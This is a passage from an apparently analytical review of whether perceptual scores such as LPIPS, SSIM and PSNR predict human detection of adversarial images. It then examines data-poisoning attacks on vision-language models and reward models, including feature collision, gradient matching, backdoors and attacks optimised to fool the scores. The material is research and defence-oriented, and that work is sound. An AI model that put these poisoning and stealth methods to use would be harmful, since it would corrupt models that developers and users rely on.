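LPIPS did better than the older scores in every column, with the largest margin on the ordinary distortions. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because the set includes shifts and warps, which SSIM was never designed to handle. On an older collection of distorted images, AlexNet's features did about as well as the best traditional score, so the large advantage in the table may not carry over to pixel noise, which doesn't shift or warp the image. LPIPS also had an advantage in the first two columns because its weights were fitted to the same kinds of distortion.

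Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people could see a distortion. Workers saw an original and a distorted patch for one second each, with a quarter-second gap between them, and said whether the two were the same. They called 72% of the distorted patches different. By the published totals, they also called at least 12% of the identical check pairs different. Methods that were better at predicting which patch people found closer to the original also tended to be better at ordering these pairs from most to least confusable, with a correlation of 0.93 across methods. This supports using LPIPS to rank differences, but LPIPS doesn't supply a cut-off for visibility, because its weights were fitted only to judgments of which patch is closer, and people can make those judgments even when both distortions are obvious.

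The choice of training data and network also matters. *PerceptNet* (2019) reports that networks trained on these patches do poorly on collections with fewer kinds of distortion, and vice versa. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites a 2022 finding that features from more accurate classifiers can match human judgements less well when used in LPIPS.

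### Why a threshold does not carry over between papers

In the documentation for *lpips 0.1.4*, the standard LPIPS software, Zhang (2021) lists versions built on AlexNet (the default), VGG and SqueezeNet, and asks researchers to say which they used. Each version has its own channels and learned weights, so a score of 0.05 from one may not mean the same as 0.05 from another. Users can also switch off the learned weights.

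Input scale can cause a less obvious difference in scores. The LPIPS software is designed for pixel values between −1 and 1. If a researcher supplies values between 0 and 1, it still returns a number, but the network receives a pale image with half the intended contrast and a perturbation half as large. The implementation described in Lightning AI's *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)* has a setting for the input range, which also defaults to −1 to 1. Similarly, if the SSIM constants are set for a range of 0 to 255 but the pixel values run from 0 to 1, C₂ is much larger than the variances and almost any pair of images scores close to 1.

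Published LPIPS scores at the same budget differ widely. Liu and colleagues report a mean of 0.011 for the fast gradient sign method at 8/255. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports 0.09 at the same budget. A limit of 0.05 would pass an image with the mean score from the first study but fail one with the mean score from the second.

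| | Liu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Eddoubi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at 8/255 | Fast gradient sign method | Projected gradient descent | Projected gradient descent |
| Models under attack | Classifiers | Classifiers | Seven detectors of AI-generated images |
| Pictures | Six collections, five of small images | Six collections, five of small images | 256 × 256 crops |
| Network used for LPIPS | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
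| Mean SSIM | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.85 |
| Mean LPIPS | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.09 |

The type of attack does not explain the gap. The RAID images come from projected gradient descent, and Liu and colleagues report an LPIPS score of only 0.005 for that attack, which raises the ratio from about 8 to about 18. The models under attack may matter, though neither paper tests this. LPIPS measures changes in a network's features, so a perturbation that disturbs seven networks at once could also disturb the one that computes the score.

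Image size probably explains part of the difference, and the SSIM values are some help in checking this because they do not depend on any network. An 11-pixel window covers a third of the width of a 32 × 32 picture but only 4% of the width of a RAID crop, so windows in the small picture will often contain outlines and strong contrast, while many in the crop will be smooth. As a rough check, suppose that one typical patch represents each set of images and that the MSE was 35 in both, the value Liu and colleagues measured. The formula for noise then matches an SSIM of 0.957 if the patch's standard deviation is 19 levels, and 0.85 if it is 8. Smoother windows could therefore account for the difference in SSIM.

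Image size affects LPIPS because it determines the size of the network's feature grid. By its third layer, AlexNet reduces a 32 × 32 picture to a single position, while a 256 × 256 crop still has a grid of 15 × 15. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they enlarged the small pictures before scoring them, and neither paper names the network or the input scale. The gap could come from any combination of these factors, so it does not establish that one set of perturbations is 8 or 18 times more visible than the other.

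A threshold is hard to interpret even within one dataset. Across the RAID images at 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS is 0.07, nearly as large as the mean of 0.09, so images with the same budget get very different scores. The mean rises to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, while the mean SSIM falls to 0.63 and then 0.47. The first doubling of the budget multiplies mean LPIPS by about 2.7 and the second by about 1.7, so the score is not proportional to the amount of noise.

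Eddoubi and colleagues write that a lower LPIPS is evidence of less measured distortion but does not establish that people would fail to see the change, and they decline to call the RAID perturbations imperceptible. The same caution applies to Glaze and Nightshade, two programs that artists use to protect their work from AI training, which use LPIPS to limit how much they change an image. For others to reuse an LPIPS threshold, a paper would at least have to state the network, the software version, the input scale and the size at which it scored the images. It would also need evidence from people that the threshold separates visible from invisible changes.

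### All three scores need the original

An attacker always has the original and can calculate any of these scores before releasing an image. Someone who reviews images collected from the web usually has only the altered version, so they cannot calculate them. A reported PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS score describes the difference a person would face when comparing the two images. Separate research, which Zhang and colleagues mention, scores the quality of single images without a reference.

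Finding another copy of the picture may not help either, unless it lines up with the suspect image pixel for pixel. Suppose a textured patch has a standard deviation of 50 levels and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring pixels. Shifting it sideways by one pixel gives an MSE of 500, a PSNR of 21 dB and an SSIM of 0.90. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels to the unshifted patch gives a PSNR of 30 dB and an SSIM of 0.99. A reviewer comparing copies with the original would therefore get worse scores for a clean but slightly misaligned copy than for a poisoned copy in perfect alignment.

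## How well the scores predict human detection

A high PSNR or a low LPIPS supports a claim of stealth only if people notice fewer of the images that score well. Researchers have tested this on adversarial images by calculating correlations between the scores and people's answers. A correlation of 1 means that people's answers rise exactly in step with the score, and 0 means that the score is no help. Pearson's r looks for a straight-line relationship, while Spearman's rank correlation compares only the two orderings. Published values range from 0.98 to slightly below zero, largely because the studies correlated different things. (Correlations with PSNR and SSIM are normally negative, since higher values mean closer images. The minus signs are left out below.)

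### Judging an image beside its original

The best-known evidence for LPIPS comes from Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They repeated Zhang and colleagues' same-or-different test with adversarial images, showing Mechanical Turk workers a photograph and an altered copy for one second each, in random order. They used seven attacks at three strengths each. Two added noise under L-infinity and L2 budgets, one altered JPEG frequency components, one warped the picture slightly, and one recoloured it. The other two were new and limited LPIPS instead of a pixel norm. Workers made about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs, and said the images differed in 4.1% of the check pairs, which were identical.

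Across 21 combinations of attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of r = 0.94 between the share of image pairs that workers called different and the mean LPIPS distance, computed using AlexNet. L2 and SSIM correlated less well with the workers' judgments, and even LPIPS with an untrained network did better than L2. For example, a recolouring and a noise pattern that people notice about equally often have very different L2 distances but similar LPIPS scores.

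If the 21 points were independent, the 95% confidence interval for an r of 0.94 would run from about 0.86 to 0.98. The true uncertainty is larger because the points come from seven attacks, each at three strengths, and any score that rises with an attack's strength will correlate with human detection partly for that reason. The attacks also targeted classifiers hardened against them, so the perturbations may not look like those that fool an ordinary classifier.

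Older and simpler scores also do well when noise is the only distortion. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) used 360 images, made by applying six noise attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs. Eighteen people in a calibrated viewing room saw each image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). They sat seven picture heights from the screen, where each degree of visual angle covers about 37 image pixels. The finest noise therefore falls near 18 cycles per degree, where the eye is fairly insensitive.

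| Score | Pearson's r, after fitting a curve | Spearman's correlation | Typical error, in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| PSNR | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| SSIM | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| L2 norm | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.52 | 0.65 | 1.12 |

MAD (most apparent distortion) is an older score that treats barely visible and obvious distortions differently. The study did not test LPIPS.

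Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring visible damage and that image-quality scores should replace them. Their results support this for L-infinity but not for L2. PSNR and L2 have exactly the same Spearman correlation, as expected for images of equal size. PSNR has a higher r only because the fitted curve suits it better. L2 also ordered the images slightly better than SSIM.

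These correlations are high partly because the images varied so much. The budgets for the fast gradient sign method ran from 0.002 to 0.4. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, 8/255 would be 0.031. Almost any score can separate a nearly untouched photograph from a badly damaged one, but a claim of stealth depends on changes near the threshold of visibility. PSNR's typical error of 0.36 points is over a third of the step between "imperceptible" and "perceptible, but not annoying", so PSNR alone will sometimes put an image in the wrong category.

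Ratings like these also measure something slightly different from detection. In *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020), ten volunteers looked at an adversarial image and its original for two seconds and graded the altered one from 1 to 5. A 5 covered images with "almost imperceptible distortion" and a 4 meant slight distortion, so an average of 4 could mean that every volunteer saw the change in every image.

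### Judging an image without its original

Across 23 attack settings, Liu and colleagues correlated 24 measures with the share of images that students flagged. They did this for all three viewing conditions, so the results show how the correlations change when students can no longer see the original. The table gives Spearman correlations.

| Score | Original shown | Similar clean images shown | No reference | Noise attacks only, similar clean images shown | Noise attacks only, no reference |
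|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Eleven of the 24 measures had a correlation above 0.7 with human detection when the original image was shown, but none did when it wasn't. The differences between LPIPS, PSNR, SSIM and L2 in the first column are too small to establish which of the four is best. Each correlation uses one data point per attack setting, so a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.57 to 0.91.

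The correlations are weaker without the original mostly because they combine different kinds of attack. The scores measure how far an image is from its original, but viewers who can't see the original have to judge whether the image itself looks wrong. An Instagram-style filter had a mean PSNR of 12.6 dB, the worst of any attack in the study. Students who saw the original noticed 98.6% of the filtered images, but those without it flagged only 33% to 39%. The noise-based evasion attacks all had a mean PSNR above 30 dB, yet students with similar clean images for reference flagged about half of them.

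The scores also predict detection poorly for other kinds of change, even when observers can see the original. BadNets, which puts a small black-and-white square in the corner of the picture, had a mean SSIM of 0.953, the same as AutoPGD, which spreads faint noise across the whole image. SSIM averages over the whole image, but an observer only has to notice the patch. On average, students noticed 92.7% of the images from patch attacks. WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, had a mean PSNR of 33.6 dB, well within the range for noise attacks, but students noticed only 28.5% of its images, far fewer than for most noise attacks.

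Most of the scores recover when the comparison includes only noise attacks. LPIPS reaches 0.81 when viewers see similar clean images, slightly higher than its value for all attacks when viewers see the original alongside. This fits the earlier evidence that people can recognise noise without a reference, since adding noise would then both increase the difference from the original and make the picture look more suspicious.

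The L-infinity norm had almost no correlation with detection among the noise attacks. Half of these attacks had the same budget of 8/255, so their norms barely differed. The norm also gave the wrong order for some of the others. The Carlini–Wagner attack had a larger maximum change on average than the fast gradient sign method, although students who saw the originals noticed it less than any other attack. Papers that compare noise attacks by ε alone therefore use the measure with the weakest support in this study.

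### One image at a time

A correlation across attacks is not enough for a curator to tell whether people would notice a particular image. *SCOOTER* tested 15 measures image by image, separately for each of six attacks with no pixel-norm limit. Three of them recolour the picture (SemanticAdv, cAdv and Natural Color Fool). The others (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) edit it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The last two columns of the table give Spearman correlations with participants' average rating of how real each image looked, and positive values mean agreement with people. The number of ratings per image is calculated from the published totals.

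| Attack | Altered images rated | Ratings per image | TOPIQ | Best of the 15 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 422 | 8.8 | 0.46 | TOPIQ, 0.46 |
| cAdv | 893 | 3.4 | −0.06 | PieAPP, 0.17 |
| Natural Color Fool | 1,839 | 1.7 | 0.13 | PSNR, 0.15 |
| DiffAttack | 1,125 | 2.2 | 0.27 | TOPIQ, 0.27 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 10.4 | 0.10 | TOPIQ, 0.10 |
| ACA | 1,099 | 2.3 | 0.14 | TOPIQ, 0.14 |

TOPIQ and PieAPP both use neural networks to score image quality. TOPIQ agreed with people most consistently, but its correlation exceeded 0.3 for only one of the six attacks. Neither LPIPS nor SSIM was the best measure for any attack.

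These results look irreconcilable with an r of 0.94, but averaging alone can produce a gap of that size. Suppose that an attack's overall strength moves both the score and people's answers, with a variance of 1 from attack to attack. Suppose also that the score and the answers each vary from image to image with a variance of 4, for unrelated reasons. If all the single images from all the attacks go into one calculation, the correlation is

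$$\frac{1}{1+4} = 0.2.$$

Averaging over 133 images per setting, the average number in the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, shrinks the unrelated variation and gives

$$\frac{1}{1+4/133} \approx 0.97.$$

In this example, the correlation is 0 within a single attack at a fixed strength, so a score that is excellent for comparing attacks is useless for choosing between two images from one attack. *SCOOTER* calculated its correlations within attacks, which is the hardest of these tests.

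Averaging isn't the whole explanation, since Fezza and colleagues also worked with single images and found correlations above 0.9. Unlike *SCOOTER*, though, they varied the strength of each attack very widely, used only noise, showed the original image and had 18 ratings per image.

The small number of ratings per image also limits how well any score can correlate with them. Suppose people's disagreement about one image has four times the variance of the real differences between images. A perfect score would then correlate at only about 0.55 with an average of 1.7 ratings, and at about 0.85 with an average of 10.4. The low correlations for Natural Color Fool are therefore partly due to its few ratings per image. Participants also gave that attack an average of −1.69 on a scale that ends at −2 ("definitely modified"), which leaves little variation to predict. The low correlations for AdvPP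 are harder to explain, because it had the most ratings per image and the most convincing pictures, yet no measure did better than 0.10.

The measures that compare whole collections of images instead of pairs did worse still. The Fréchet distance compares the features of all the altered images with those of all the real ones, and a lower value is supposed to mean more realistic images. Natural Color Fool, which participants found the least convincing attack, had the best distance (147), and AdvPP had the worst (1,865). *SCOOTER* treats this reversal as evidence against relying on automatic measures, but the number of images may explain much of it. Natural Color Fool fooled the classifier on about 2,700 photographs and AdvPP on only 241, and estimates of this distance tend to be higher with fewer images.

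### When an attack optimises the score

These correlations describe the attacks in the study, most of which did not take the score into account. An attacker who searches for the most effective change within an LPIPS or SSIM limit will favour changes whose visibility the score underestimates.

Laidlaw and colleagues derive the best small step for an attack with an LPIPS limit. It points in the direction

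$$\delta^* \propto (J^\top J)^{-1}\,\nabla f,$$

where ∇f is the direction that increases the classifier's error fastest, and J records how much each pixel change moves the features that LPIPS compares. Because of the inverse, the attack takes long steps in directions where the features hardly respond. If people don't see those changes either, this is exactly what the attacker wants. If people do see them, the attack produces visible changes with a good score.

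Suppose an image can change in only two ways, which are equally visible and equally useful to the attacker, but the score counts the second at a tenth of its visible size. Within a score limit of 1, a change that uses both equally has a visible size of at most about 1.4. The optimal attack uses the second almost exclusively and reaches about 10, roughly seven times the visible size for the same score. Someone who validated the score only on changes that use both equally would not have found this error.

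SSIM does not always match what people see. It tolerates strong noise along clean edges, where people see it easily, so optimising an attack for SSIM can push noise there. The changes at which Sen and colleagues' observers stopped were also all just visible, but their values of 1 − SSIM varied widely.

There is some evidence that LPIPS predicts detection even when an attack is optimised under it. Two of the seven attacks in the same-or-different experiment worked within an LPIPS limit, so they account for 6 of the 21 points behind the r of 0.94. If people had noticed those images far more often than their scores implied, the correlation would probably have been lower. But the overall correlation could be high despite a moderate shift in six points, and a more determined search or a different network might reveal other gaps. Anyone who optimises an attack under LPIPS therefore still needs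 to test the images on people.

### Attacks on the scores themselves

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so it is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 cases in which everyone had chosen the same one of two distorted patches as closer to the original. They perturbed the chosen patch until the measure being tested ranked it as the more distant one. Every measure they tried, old or new, could be fooled this way. In one example, noise with a root-mean-square change of 2.1 levels (a PSNR of about 42 dB relative to the unperturbed version) reversed LPIPS's ranking. Some perturbations built to fool LPIPS also fooled other measures, so a second score is not a fully independent check.

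Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched for noise that raises LPIPS as far as possible within an L-infinity limit of 0.05. Nearly all their test photographs ended up with an LPIPS above 0.5, which they treat as the point where people can see a difference. They consider the noise nearly imperceptible and conclude that LPIPS is badly wrong.

Two problems weaken that conclusion. A limit of 0.05 is almost 13 levels, and in several of the earlier experiments people noticed the changes in most images at 8 levels, so some of these high scores may be justified. The threshold of 0.5 is also doubtful. Ghazanfari and colleagues take it from Laidlaw and colleagues, who used no learned weights and took the square root of the summed differences. The formula in *R-LPIPS* has learned weights and no square root, so 0.5 need not mean the same thing on the two scales.

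*LipSim* (2023) reports a similar weakness in DreamSim, a newer learned score, which can give large distances to images that look identical.

Researchers have tried several ways to make the scores more robust. E-LPIPS averages the score over many randomly transformed copies of the images, though Ghazanfari and colleagues doubt that this stops a determined attacker. Ghildyal and Liu changed the network inside LPIPS so that slight misalignment affects the score less. *LipSim* proposes a score with provable robustness.

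R-LPIPS, the robust version of LPIPS proposed by Ghazanfari and colleagues, is trained adversarially. An attacker adds noise to one of the distorted patches, and the network learns to match the judgement people made before the noise was added. This training reduces agreement with people on ordinary distortions from 74.6% to 70.9%. When an attack perturbs one of the two patches by up to 8/255, agreement is 66.3% for R-LPIPS and 64.2% for LPIPS. The gain is larger for flaws made by neural networks, where agreement is 75.2% for R-LPIPS and 70.0% for LPIPS. These figures are valid only if people would still choose the same patch after the attack, which is uncertain at 8/255.

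These repairs mainly address cases where the score is high although people see little or no difference. For a claim of stealth, the dangerous error is a low score for a visible change, and a robust score can make that error more likely. Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for noise that would raise R-LPIPS as much as possible, but changes of up to 13 levels left it far below 0.5. A limit of 0.5 on R-LPIPS would therefore allow a lot of noise that people can see.

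The same problem affects their test of a defence trained against LPIPS-limited attacks. On CIFAR-10, that classifier labelled 9.8% of images correctly under the stronger of the original attacks with an LPIPS limit of 0.5, and 0.2% under the same attack with an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5. But the R-LPIPS limit probably allows larger changes, so the comparison doesn't show that the R-LPIPS attack is stronger when the changes are equally visible.

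### What a paper can claim from a score

If two noise attacks alter the same photographs at the same size, and the same software scores the results, people will probably notice the attack with the better PSNR or LPIPS less often on average. The correlations among noise attacks support this expectation as long as neither attack optimised that score, but they don't support predictions about individual images.

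Even an excellent score doesn't justify calling an attack imperceptible. The Carlini–Wagner images in the study by Liu and colleagues had a mean PSNR of 44.3 dB, a mean SSIM of 0.996 and a mean LPIPS of about 0.0002. Students who also saw the originals noticed a difference in nearly a quarter of these images, far more often than in identical pairs. Liu and colleagues accept that scores could replace a user study of noise attacks if the limits are strict enough. They advise that an average change of 5 to 8 levels per pixel value is too strong to go unnoticed.

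To turn a score into a detection rate, researchers would have to calibrate it. They could show people attacked images at several strengths, mixed with unaltered ones, and measure how the hit and false-alarm rates change with the score. The resulting curve would apply to similar noise on similar pictures under similar viewing conditions. For recolouring, warping or any other change that people will judge without seeing the original, the score alone measures only how far the image is from its original.

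## How poisoning papers trade visibility against attack strength

Attackers choose a perturbation budget before anyone can score or inspect the result. A larger budget usually makes the attack stronger but the noise more visible. Most recent poisoning papers use 8/255 and report how often the attack works, but give little evidence of how often people would notice the noise.

### Why a larger budget gives a closer match

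A feature-collision poison has to look like one image while its features resemble those of another. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, use this method to make vision-language models misdescribe pictures. As a function of the budget, the smallest feature distance their attacker can reach is

$$D(\varepsilon)=\min_{\|x_p-x_d\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|F(x_p)-F(x_o)\|_2.$$

Here x_d is the image that the poison x_p should look like, x_o is an image of whatever the attacker wants the model to misread, and F is the model's vision encoder, which turns a picture into features. Every image within 4/255 of x_d is also within 8/255 of it, so an attacker with the larger limit can use all the same images and more. Increasing ε can therefore lower D but never raise it.

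A simplified encoder shows how fast it falls. Suppose the encoder computes a single linear feature, on which the two images differ by g. As in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, changing n pixel values by ε each can shift the feature by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights, so

$$D(\varepsilon)=\max(0,\ g-\varepsilon mn).$$

For a 224 × 224 photograph, n is 150,528. If m is 0.002 and g is 10, a budget of 4/255 closes a little under half the gap, and 8/255 closes 94% of it. About 8.5/255 closes it completely, and a larger budget adds visible noise without improving the poison. If the two images differed twice as much, the attacker would need about 17/255 to close the gap.

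Real encoders have many features, and a pixel change that helps match one may spoil the match on another. The overall match is therefore rarely perfect, and the curve bends gradually instead of stopping at zero. We should still expect the gain from a larger budget to shrink at some point, and that point to depend on the pair of images and the encoder.

Besides a close feature match, attack success depends on the victim training on the poison and on the trained model applying what it learned to new images. Success can therefore level off before the feature distance does, or keep rising for a while after the distance has leveled off.

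### From a penalty to a limit of 8/255

*Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), the classic work on feature collision, set no hard limit on the size of the perturbation. Its attacker minimises the squared feature distance plus a constant times the squared L2 distance from the base image. A larger constant penalises pixel changes more heavily. The resulting perturbation is small for an easy pair of images and large for a difficult one, so the method does not guarantee how little any particular image will change.

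A hard limit caps the change to every image, but it gives the attacker no reason to stay below the cap. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a study of attacks on already trained models, reports that the largest change reached exactly 8/255 in every combination of model and dataset it tested.

Hidden Trigger used feature collision to plant a backdoor, and most of Liu and colleagues' participants noticed images from the group of attacks that includes it. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) matched gradients instead of features. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the model's parameters. The attacker alters the poison so that its gradient aligns with the one that would make the model misclassify a chosen target, so the poison's features no longer need to resemble another image's.

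Attacks on vision-language and image-generating models have adopted both methods, usually with a limit of 8/255. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses gradient matching against direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. For example, a poison might be a photograph of a blue car with the answer "blue" correctly marked as better than "red". Its altered pixels would still train the model to call red cars blue.

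*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies feature collision to the human preferences that developers use to improve image generators. Annotators see two pictures for the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the generator learns to produce pictures that the reward model scores highly. The attacker submits a good picture of fruit without strawberries, altered so that its features resemble those of strawberries, together with a clearly worse picture. Annotators prefer the good one, and the reward model learns to favour strawberries whenever the prompt asks for fruit.

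| Work | What the attacker had access to | Budget | Poisons, relative to clean data | Success | Human test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5 (336 × 336 pixels) | 8/255 | 1.4% | Over 95% (Trump named as Biden), over 80% (engine light read as fuel light) | Of the model's answers |
| Jian and Yang | The whole of Qwen3-VL-2B | 8/255 | 2% or 5% | 66.5% to 98.0%, depending on the task | None (image scores and an AI judge) |
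| Duan and colleagues | Image encoder inside the reward model | 8/255 | 2% | The reward model preferred the attacker's concept in 88% to 100% of pairs | A blind study, in the supplement |

The success rates are not comparable between rows because the first two are based on wrong answers from the finished model, while the last is based on the preferences of a reward model, one step before the generator. Duan and colleagues report that the finished generators produced the attacker's concept in up to 96.88% of their images.

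Some papers treat the limit itself as proof of stealth. *Phantasia* (2026), which plants backdoors in vision-language models, states that its L-infinity constraint "ensures visual imperceptibility", but gives no value at that point. It also uses random noise as the trigger because cameras produce similar noise in poor light. The similarity to camera noise is a better argument, but it supports only the claim that the picture looks ordinary when viewed on its own.

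### Shadowcast and its fifty poisons

Shadowcast attacks instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train a vision-language model on captioned images so that it can answer questions about images. Xu and colleagues started with 3,500 clean image-caption pairs and added 5 to 200 poisons. In one task, each poison pairs an accurate caption naming Joe Biden with a photograph of him, altered so that its features resemble those of a photograph of Donald Trump. The trained model then identifies Trump as Biden in ordinary photographs.

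With 30 poisons, the attack succeeded on over 60% of the test pictures in the two tasks that swap one label for another. With 50, it succeeded on over 95% of the Trump photographs and over 80% of the dashboard pictures, where success meant that the model labelled a check-engine light as a low-fuel warning. Two further tasks tested whether the attack could make the model generate text supporting a false view, such as that junk food is healthy. In the other of these two tasks, a model trained only on clean data already described video games as good for physical health for about half the test pictures, so a 50% success rate would mean the attack had no effect.

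All of these results use a perturbation budget ε of 8/255. The curves in the paper and its appendices plot success against the number of poisons but never against ε, so they don't show whether a hundred poisons at 4/255 would work as well as fifty at 8/255 or have almost no effect.

The appendices and robustness tests do cover other changes to the setup:

| Change | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
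| JPEG compression of all training images | Still effective in three of the four tasks |
| The same, with poisons built to survive compression | Higher success in most cases |
| Random resizing and cropping during training | Still effective in all four tasks |
| The same, with poisons built to survive it | Higher success |
| Poisons built with a different model | Weaker, but generally effective |
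| MiniGPT-v2 as the victim instead of LLaVA-1.5 | Over 50% success with about 50 poisons |

Heavy JPEG compression discards fine detail first, so a perturbation that survives it probably consists largely of coarser patterns, which people see more easily. An attacker who builds poisons to survive compression may therefore make them more visible without changing ε. Xu and colleagues don't report whether these poisons look different from ones not built to survive compression.

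They also did not ask people to judge the poison images. In their human evaluation, 11 participants read the models' answers about unaltered test photographs, checked whether the answers matched the attacker's aim, and rated them for coherence and relevance to the picture. The claim that human inspection cannot detect the poisons rests on a few clean and poisoned images printed side by side, which the paper calls "almost indistinguishable".

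Printed examples are weak evidence because readers see them small. Visibility also depends on the subject. At least one of the fuel-light poisons is captioned as a petrol-pump icon, and icons usually have large areas of flat colour, where noise is easier to see. People in the earlier experiments flagged from 27% to over 80% of single images at 8/255, so somebody could probably spot at least one of Shadowcast's fifty poisons, although finding them among 3,500 other images is a separate problem.

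### How success changes with the budget

Duan and colleagues provide the clearest data on how the strength of a recent poisoning attack varies with its perturbation budget, ε. They kept the share of poisons at 2% and varied ε from 2/255 to 32/255. As ε increased, the feature distance between the poison and its target dropped steeply, then flattened from about 8/255, much as the simple linear model suggests. Both measures of how far the reward model had shifted peaked at 8/255. At that budget, one measure was higher than for an attacker who could supply pictures openly showing the target concept and mark them as preferred.

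The peak needs explaining, since a larger budget can't make the best available match worse. The search may have failed to find the best match in the larger space, or the differences above 8/255 may be chance variation. Stronger noise could also have given the reward model something else to learn from, such as the noise itself. The curve isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities, but it suggests that this attacker had little to gain from going above 8/255.

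Visibility also affects this attack because annotators supply the labels. If they disliked the noise enough to choose the other picture, the poison would train the reward model in the opposite direction from what the attacker wants. But the attacker makes the other picture worse, so annotators could see the noise and still choose the poisoned picture, which means their choice doesn't show that they missed the noise.

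Tests on finished models are only indirect evidence about poisoning, since they leave out the training step, but they do show that the point of diminishing returns varies with the attacker's goal. *PrivMark* (2026) describes a perturbation that people could add to their own photographs to stop vision-language models from revealing private information. The rate at which models refused to answer levelled off at 75% to 80% once the perturbation limit reached 8/255, while the effect on keeping private details out of descriptions rose sharply only once the limit reached 16/255. The paper attributes this to refusals depending on a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step, which a small perturbation is enough to change.

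PrivMark uses 26/255 by default and calls the result visually subtle, but supports this with only one example image. The description is doubtful, because in the tests on faces, people picked out the altered image in 88% of pairs at only 16/255.

In *Chain of Attack*, Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024) tried to make five models describe a picture as if it showed something else. They built the perturbations with a separate model and had no access to the five they attacked. The table shows how closely each attacked model's answer resembled the attacker's chosen text, averaged over five text encoders. Higher values mean a closer match.

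| Model under attack | Unaltered image | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 44.2 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| SmallCap | 48.1 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| Unidiffuser | 40.2 | 75.2 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| LLaVA-7B | 44.6 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 49.3 |
| LLaVA-13B | 44.3 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 46.0 |

Quadrupling the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 added less than one point for every model. Xie and colleagues suggest a value such as 8 as a compromise between strength and image quality. These figures support going no higher, but the table has no budget below 8/255, so it offers little evidence against a smaller one. The only evidence about smaller values is one example picture, whose captions came close to the target text from 8/255 upwards.

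The curve is flat for at least two reasons. Against ViECap, the attack already succeeded 98.4% of the time at 8/255, which left almost no room for improvement. Against LLaVA-7B, it succeeded only 14.5% of the time, and a larger budget hardly helped, probably because the attacker built the perturbation using another model and it exploited features that LLaVA doesn't share with that model.

This doesn't hold for all attacks on unfamiliar models, though. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks*, success against Gemini rose steeply between 8/255 and 16/255. Attackers and defenders therefore can't use a plateau in one paper to infer where the plateau is for a different method and victim model.

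Results were less orderly with much larger budgets. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) altered photographs so that a vision-language model would no longer find a particular object in them. They compared limits of 20/255 and 51/255 with no limit.

| Limit per pixel value | BLIP-2 still found the object | SSIM | InstructBLIP still found the object | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
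| 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 39.6% | 0.937 |
| 51/255 | 12.2% | 0.804 | 7.9% | 0.638 |
| None | 6.1% | 0.893 | 10.5% | 0.864 |

Removing the perturbation limit gave better SSIM scores than a limit of 51/255, and on BLIP-2 it also hid the object more often. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this to texture. The noise in their examples is easy to see in flat regions but hard to see in textured ones, and they conclude that the right limit depends on the region. This agrees with vision research on masking, but the averages in the table can't confirm it because they don't separate flat regions from textured ones. The stopping rule may also have contributed, because the program stopped once the model no longer found the object, and an attack without a limit may have reached that point after disturbing less of the picture.

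### What an attacker can use instead of a larger budget

The strongest evidence that ε doesn't determine attack strength comes from Jian and Yang's experiment on Qwen3-VL-2B. They compared several ways of poisoning the same tasks, with the same share of poisons for each task. The methods in the first four rows below alter the images within a pixel limit, 8/255 by default. The method in the last row leaves the images unchanged and swaps the better and worse answers.

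| Method | Trump named as Biden (2% poisons) | Red car called blue (5%) | Red light called green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Gradient matching, random choice of poisons | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Gradient matching, strongest poisons chosen | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Answers swapped | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

On the traffic lights, success ranged from 1% to 98% among attacks with the same limit. Gradient matching also did about as well as swapping the answers, though a reviewer could catch swapped answers by reading them. The 8/255 limit is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a poison is.

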